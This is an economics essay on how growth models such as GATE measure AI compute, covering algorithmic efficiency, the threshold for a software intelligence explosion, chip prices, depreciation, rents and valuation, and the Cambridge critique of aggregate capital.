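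Algorithmic progress can reduce training compute and inference compute by very different factors. Suppose a new method cuts the training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 100, and the developer follows the Chinchilla rule. The new model then has about a tenth of the weights and trains on a tenth of the text. If the operations per token are proportional to the number of weights, running the model takes a tenth of the compute. The same chips can then run ten times as many digital workers, but GATE would have 100 times as many if S were estimated from training. OpenAI found that training and inference compute fell at nearly the same rate for one image classifier, but that doesn't rule out a gap for language models.

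GATE's automation curve is less vulnerable, because a modeller can stretch its horizontal axis to match an exponent such as 1.25. It is hard to know how far to stretch it, though, because the curve extends many orders of magnitude beyond any existing model.

The *GATE* paper also acknowledges a second limitation, which concerns steps that must happen in sequence. It cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. More chips can't remove these delays. GATE's default threshold for full automation is 10³⁶·⁵ eFLOP, which takes about 3 × 10³² physical FLOP even with S at its ceiling of 10,000. Extra inference could replace some of the training, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100, but that still leaves a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. In GATE, a tenfold better algorithm and ten times as many chips raise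 effective compute equally. Near this limit, the better algorithm would help more because it needs fewer operations, while the extra chips would mostly sit idle. The paper accepts that full automation could come earlier or later than predicted using a single index.

### AI that improves its own software

The distinction between better algorithms and larger training runs matters most when AI does the research. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which can lead to still better algorithms. Some researchers think this loop could cause a "software intelligence explosion", meaning extremely fast progress without more chips. Whether the loop can do this depends on how steeply the returns to research diminish.

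GATE's equation for software shows the threshold. With R as research effort, software efficiency grows at the rate

(dS/dt)/S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace, λ is the effect of more research effort, and φ is how quickly progress gets harder as software improves. GATE measures research effort, R, in dollars. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort is proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−φ). Progress speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than φ, and slows down if λ is smaller. The threshold is r = 1, where r is λ/φ. This r plays the same role as in the condition r + d > 1 for runaway economic growth, with d equal to zero because the stock of chips is fixed.

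Davidson describes a common way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency tripled while research inputs doubled, r would be log 3/log 2, or about 1.6, which is enough for a software explosion. But if half of the growth in efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) came from using the same algorithms on larger runs, research alone would give an r of only about 0.8. The chip stock is nearly fixed during a software explosion, so 0.8 is the relevant figure. Scale-dependent gains make compute a bottleneck because the algorithms can't deliver their full benefit until the runs grow.

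The earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper implies roughly a half. Forethought calculates from the paper's figures that efficiency doubled every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with training compute growing as it did, and would have doubled every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even at the slower rate, almost all of the gain came from the Transformer, so efficiency would grow much more slowly in a period without a comparable discovery.

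In his review for Epoch AI, Ho points to an error in the opposite direction. Existing estimates of r assumed that efficiency grew 3× a year, but he now thinks 10× is closer. By Davidson's formula, that would roughly double r and cancel the correction for scale. Relying on the two to cancel would be rash, because Ho's 10× includes better data and post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

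Davidson agrees that scale-dependent gains inflate r, but thinks the effect is small if companies compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's. The company in his invented example can remove the effect of scale from its 3.3× gain by training its 2026 algorithms with only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025, a third of what its 2026 model took. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. This is about three-quarters of the original gain on a logarithmic scale, so r falls by about a quarter.

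A quarter could still matter if r is only slightly above 1. But Davidson's numbers imply a change of slope in a single year about as large as the one in the first table. The changes to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested raised its exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. At that size, tripling compute raises the gain by just 5%, and r hardly changes. As a point about measurement, Davidson's argument seems right for any year without an architectural change as large as the Transformer.

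Researchers might not have found the 2026 algorithms without the larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent innovation can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a shortage of compute also makes it harder to discover. Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction. In a review, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Finding out which innovations work at scale therefore takes large experiments, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many.

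Forethought compares possible innovations to pools that open up as training runs grow. With fixed compute, AI researchers could use only the pools already open, which humans have studied most. The same picture can also support an explosion. If AI takes over research when the largest runs use 10³² FLOP, it may find pools that nobody has explored, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to what is in them.

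Recent progress is evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. In a post reported by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that a large part of the recent gains in AI capability came from better algorithms, which let models reach a higher level with the same compute or less. Ho had also noticed that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, but thought better data was the more likely reason. If AI can keep improving its own training data, compute may constrain progress less than the experiments on model design suggest. Ho still expects compute to hold back an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

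## Where prices enter a physical measure of compute

A list of chips and their data sheets is enough to calculate their total FLOP at one date. A growth model needs prices as well, because they affect how many chips a given investment will buy and how long owners will keep them running. Economists also need prices to work out what the chips are worth and who earns the income from them.

### Chip prices and the seller's margin

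*GATE*'s starting value for hardware efficiency, H, is about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. It comes from dividing the H100's output of about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year by its price of $30,000.

The $30,000 is what a buyer pays, so it includes the seller's margin. Suppose (with invented figures) that an H100 costs $10,000 to make. If competition cut its price to $15,000, H would double to 2 × 10¹⁸, even though the chip's performance and the materials and labour needed to make it hadn't changed. In GATE, growth in H comes from research, so a modeller who estimated H from prices would mistake the smaller margin for technological progress.

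The margin is a particular problem for GATE because its planner divides up the whole world's output. A chip costs the planner only the resources used to make it, since the margin passes from buyer to seller, who can spend it on something else. In this example the planner gives up $10,000 of other goods per chip, so H should start at 3 × 10¹⁸. Part of a real margin pays for the seller's research, but GATE has a separate budget for hardware research, so including that part in the chip price counts it twice.

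The *GATE* paper acknowledges that large groups of chips need power supplies, cooling and fast links. The $30,000 covers none of these, which is an error in the other direction. If this equipment cost another $20,000 per chip, the two errors would cancel.

Prices affect even the count of chips already sold, because Epoch AI derives it from Nvidia's revenue and an estimated price. If the true price is 10% lower than the estimate, Nvidia sold 11% more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

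Calculating the cost of an operation also requires an interest rate, because a buyer pays for a computer once and uses it for years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, describe how the economist William Nordhaus dealt with this in his long-run price series for computing. He measured performance physically, in standardised operations per second, but then assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. On those assumptions, a $10,000 computer costs $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour. With interest at 5% it would cost 75 cents an hour, making every operation on the same machine 25% cheaper. Nordhaus used the same rates for all years, so his choice affects the level of the cost per operation in his series but not how fast it falls.

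### Wear and obsolescence

GATE removes 30% of the compute stock each year to account for both physical wear and obsolescence. Wear reduces the number of operations that chips can perform. Obsolescence makes chips worth less, because buyers can get better ones, but doesn't change how many FLOP they can perform.

Chips seem to wear out slowly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) puts their physical life at seven to nine years. It cites records from a research cluster whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82% of their H100s a year. The samples are small, with six replacements in total. A much higher failure rate of 9% a year also circulates, based on Meta's records from training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli explains that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

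At GATE's rate of 30% a year, applied continuously, only 22% of a batch of chips remains after five years. At 0.82% a year, 96% remains. How much GATE's rate distorts the compute stock depends on how fast purchases grow. If owners keep every chip for eight years and buy the same amount each year, the stock equals eight years of purchases, but GATE's rate implies only 3.3. If they keep chips as long but purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace, the stock is only about a third larger than GATE's rate implies, because most of the chips are new.

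Obsolescence is still a real cost to the owner. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft conference paper on AI in the national accounts, calculate a machine's yearly cost much as Brown does, but with falling prices as a separate term:

user cost = price × (interest rate + wear + expected yearly fall in price)

The draft's main formula for user cost subtracts the fall in the chip's price, but the derivation in its footnote requires adding it. Adding it gives a user cost of $10,500 a year for a $30,000 chip with interest at 5%, wear at 1% and a price that falls by 29% a year. Wear accounts for $300 of this and the falling price for $8,700. A depreciation rate of 30% is therefore reasonable for calculating what a chip costs its owner, but not for calculating how many FLOP it will perform next year.

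Company accounts add a third figure. According to Zeoli, the large cloud companies write chips off over six years, while pessimists think three would be right. A $30,000 chip would therefore carry an annual charge of $5,000 or $10,000 for the same operations.

### When owners retire a chip

Obsolescence removes FLOP from the compute stock when an owner switches a chip off. Suppose an old system delivers 1 PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and draws 1.4 kilowatts. At $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 8.4 cents an hour. If that much capacity rents for 10 cents an hour, the owner makes 1.6 cents an hour and keeps the system running. If the rent falls to 5 cents, the owner loses 3.4 cents an hour and retires the system, although the hardware works as well as before. This removes about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year from the stock. If electricity cost less than about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner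 would keep the system running even at the lower rent.

The interest rate can also determine which machines stay in use. Suppose the site can power only one system, and the owner could replace the old one with a new one that delivers 3 PFLOP/s on the same 1.4 kilowatts. The new system costs $6,000 and loses 15% of its value a year. Each PFLOP/s still rents for 10 cents an hour.

| | Interest at 5% | Interest at 15% |
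| --- | --- | --- |
| New system: rent minus electricity, per hour | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |
| New system: interest and depreciation, per hour | 13.7 cents | 20.5 cents |
| New system: profit per hour | 7.9 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Old system: profit per hour | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Capacity the owner chooses | 3 PFLOP/s | 1 PFLOP/s |

Anyone can count the site's FLOP afterwards without knowing the interest rate, but nobody could have predicted the count without it.

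Real chips also tend to leave service while they still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, eight years after its launch. Zeoli notes that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Some V100s are still rented out elsewhere, and in September 2026 the cheapest on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* rented for 5.3 cents an hour. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, which costs about 2 cents an hour at the electricity price above, so even this rent covers the chip's own power.

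High rents have recently extended the lives of old chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in spring 2026, as demand for AI models jumped. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after their deployment. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to power constraints and existing infrastructure. A modeller who projected the compute stock from the chips' age alone would have removed them from it too early.

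### Rents and rated speed

Rents also provide a check on adding chips up by FLOP. If that method is valid, a chip's rent should be proportional to its rated speed. The table compares the chips' approximate 8-bit ratings with early September rents from the trading platform Ornn, which the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Rent relative to an H100 | Rated speed relative to an H100 |
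| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $3.28 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2.06 | 2.5 |

Renters paid 39% more for an H200 than for an H100, although the two have the same rated speed. The premium is close to the H200's 43% advantage in memory bandwidth. A B200 rented for less than its rated speed would suggest. A stock valued at these rents would therefore weight the three chips differently from one measured in FLOP.

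The relative rents aren't stable either. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by release date and tracks each group's median advertised rent. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The newest group's median rent therefore rose from 1.2 to 5.1 times that of the oldest. Changes in which models were on offer probably explain some of this, but Hicks's method of aggregation requires fixed relative prices, and these are far from fixed.

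Even the H100's rental price is hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 from actual deals in mid-October with a median advertised price of $3.53. Ornn's September figure had risen 22% in a month, although the chip performed the same number of operations per hour throughout.

### What a given stock is worth

The value of a chip to an investor is the value today of the income it will bring in. If that income starts at d a year and shrinks at a rate δ, and the interest rate is i, the chip is worth

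q = d / (i + δ)

The table compares a chip whose income starts at $10,500 and shrinks by 30% a year with an imaginary chip that earns $1,500 a year forever.

| Interest rate | Income shrinks by 30% a year | Income lasts forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $26,250 | $15,000 |
| 20% | $21,000 | $7,500 |

The same FLOP have a different value at each interest rate, as the Cambridge critics would expect. But the effect is much weaker for the chip whose income shrinks quickly, because little of its value comes from income in the distant future. Expectations about future income matter more. If investors expected the first chip's income to shrink by 15% a year instead of 30%, its value at 5% interest would rise from $30,000 to $52,500.

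Caballero builds a theory of AI investment on this kind of revaluation. At any moment the quantity of capital, K, is fixed, but its price, q, can jump, and the owners' wealth, q × K, jumps with it. A higher q makes owners richer on paper without freeing any resources for consumption. But it also encourages investment, so a mistaken valuation can permanently change the capital stock.

In Caballero's model, investors at first expect AI capital to earn more than it does. They bid up its price and build more of it until disappointing returns correct their beliefs. If they have built enough by then, the price falls but the economy keeps a large capital stock. Otherwise, it returns to a small one. The large stock can sustain itself because it makes its owners richer, so they save more, which lowers the interest rate.

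The price of a unit of capital is the same in both lasting outcomes, but the quantity of capital and the interest rate differ. During the boom, the price differs too, so the quantity alone still doesn't determine the owners' return.

### What the owners earn

In Caballero's model, as long as companies can still find new uses for AI, capital earns exactly the wages of the workers it replaces. If a chip does half of one worker's job, its owner earns $30,000 a year where that worker's wage is $60,000, and $10,000 where it is $20,000. GATE can calculate how many workers a chip replaces, but it has no wage for converting that number into earnings.

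GATE has no market prices or interest rates either. Its designers chose a planner partly to avoid assumptions about how AI companies compete. They suggest a version with markets as future work, since market prices reflect expectations and would allow earlier tests of the model. The planner's solution does imply a value for one more chip, which is the extra consumption it makes possible. With perfect competition and no spillovers from research, this would also be the chip's market price. But a few companies dominate the markets for chips and leading models, and much of the benefit of their research goes to others.

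Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, measure AI capital in dollars instead of compute. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will reach $1,090 billion in 2027. They assume that companies invest until the expected product of the last dollar just covers depreciation and the return investors require. Under that assumption, they calculate that productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending.

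They can do this without knowing the required return, because it cancels out when they compare capital before and after the boom, provided it stays the same. If investors came to accept a lower return, or were as overoptimistic as Caballero's investors, spending would rise without any gain in productivity. A count of FLOP couldn't distinguish between these explanations, because the companies would buy the same chips in each case.

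The boom also looks larger in FLOP than in dollars. Spending in dollars grows sevenfold between 2022 and 2027. If all of it went to chips and a dollar bought 27.5% more FLOP each year, GATE's starting rate, purchases in FLOP would grow about 24-fold. The FLOP figure is more useful for estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and the dollar figure is more useful for judging whether the companies' investors will get their money back.

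### AI in the national accounts

The national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Bontadini and colleagues treat it as a combination of software, data and compute, which all fit into existing asset categories. But with cloud computing, how compute is recorded depends on whether the user buys or rents it. If a hospital buys $1 million of servers, statisticians record an investment. If it rents the same servers from a cloud company, they usually record a running expense, and the capital appears in the cloud company's industry. The hospital then appears to have no AI capital, even though it uses the same FLOP. The rapid growth of cloud services therefore makes software companies look more profitable and AI look less widespread than it is.

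Bontadini and colleagues measure the price of AI as the cost of a unit of useful output from a leading model, whichever part of the system improved, rather than pricing chips and software separately. For example, if the listed price of the service falls by 20% while the model's capability rises by 50%, the adjusted price falls to 0.8/1.5, or 53% of its old level. This measure resembles the price of effective compute in GATE, 1/(H × S), and has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a 50% rise in capability.

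The effect of a falling price of AI capital on AI's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies replace labour with AI capital when it gets cheaper. If the yearly cost of AI capital halves while wages stay the same, the amount of AI capital per worker rises by a factor of 2^σ, and AI's income relative to labour's changes by a factor of 2^(σ−1).

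| Elasticity, σ | AI capital per worker | AI's income relative to labour's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 0.71× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× |

In the first row, companies use 41% more AI capital per worker, but its owners' income falls by 29% relative to wages. Predicting relative incomes from the amount of capital also requires σ and an assumption about competition. σ is difficult to estimate because a few leading AI companies account for most of the investment, so the data largely reflect their behaviour. Bontadini and colleagues' trial price index points to wide adoption of AI in the coming years, but their other estimates suggest that companies haven't reorganised enough to benefit fully.

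### Value that collapses while capacity remains

A recent simulation study applies the Cambridge argument to AI capital. It follows Piero Sraffa, the Cambridge economist who derived prices from the methods of production in use and the division of income, without using an aggregate quantity of capital. In the first part, the researchers generated random economies, each with several industries and several possible techniques. The techniques combined labour, physical equipment, intangible assets and AI capital in different proportions, and each industry chose the cheapest technique at a given rate of profit.

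Reswitching, the return of an abandoned technique at a higher rate of profit, did not typically appear, but a related anomaly was widespread in the baseline simulations. At higher rates of profit, industries often chose techniques with more capital per worker, measured by value, whereas the textbook production function implies less. This is a problem for dollar totals such as GATE's K, but not for a FLOP total.

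The second part simulated firms over time and added sudden collapses in the value of AI assets. Suppose a company earns $400 million a year from a model, and a rival releases an equally good one for anyone to download. The company's model may lose nearly all its market value, though it runs as well as before. In the simulations, such collapses could raise physical output per worker while lowering its value in money. For instance, if AI output doubles and its price falls by 60%, revenue falls by 20%.

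When prices collapse but the capacity remains, a physical measure predicts output better than a dollar measure, though it doesn't capture the owners' loss. Such a collapse is more likely for models than for chips, because anyone can copy a model's weights. Free models may raise the value of chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for running downloadable models helps keep older Nvidia chips economically useful.

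Like Fisher in 1971, the researchers fitted a standard production function to simulated economies that had no true one. The fit was almost perfect, but some coefficients made no sense. The exponent on capital could exceed 1, and the exponent on labour could be negative, which would mean that hiring more workers reduces output. The estimates also changed greatly from one period to the next, even though the fit stayed close.

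A good fit proves little because income has to add up. Value added equals wages plus profits by definition. If labour always receives 70% of it, then

growth of value added = 0.7 × (growth of labour + growth of wages) + 0.3 × (growth of capital + growth of its rate of return)

When wages and the rate of return follow smooth trends, regressing output on labor and capital will give exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3, whatever the technology. Measuring capital in FLOP doesn't avoid this problem. The income of chip owners always equals the number of FLOP multiplied by the average income per FLOP, so output still equals wages plus capital income.

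Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, complain that economists now ignore such criticisms. The usual mainstream defence is that all aggregates are approximations and should be judged by how well they predict. On this view, anomalies that are possible in theory don't matter if they are rare in practice. Aggregation also works in some cases where it seems unlikely to. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can together behave like a single smooth production function for the whole economy, but the result requires the quality of AI to vary between firms in a particular way. Other economists avoid the problem by keeping as many separate types of capital as they need and aggregating only across producers.

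Prediction is a fair test, and the simulation study doesn't settle whether aggregate measures pass it, because the researchers built economies in which aggregation had to fail. But models of AI make their most striking predictions about economies whose mix of capital and prices would be very different from any in the data. A close fit to past output only weakly supports these predictions, since the simulated economies produced close fits too. It would be more convincing if an equation fitted to FLOP and output up to 2025 predicted later years better than one fitted to dollars of AI capital.
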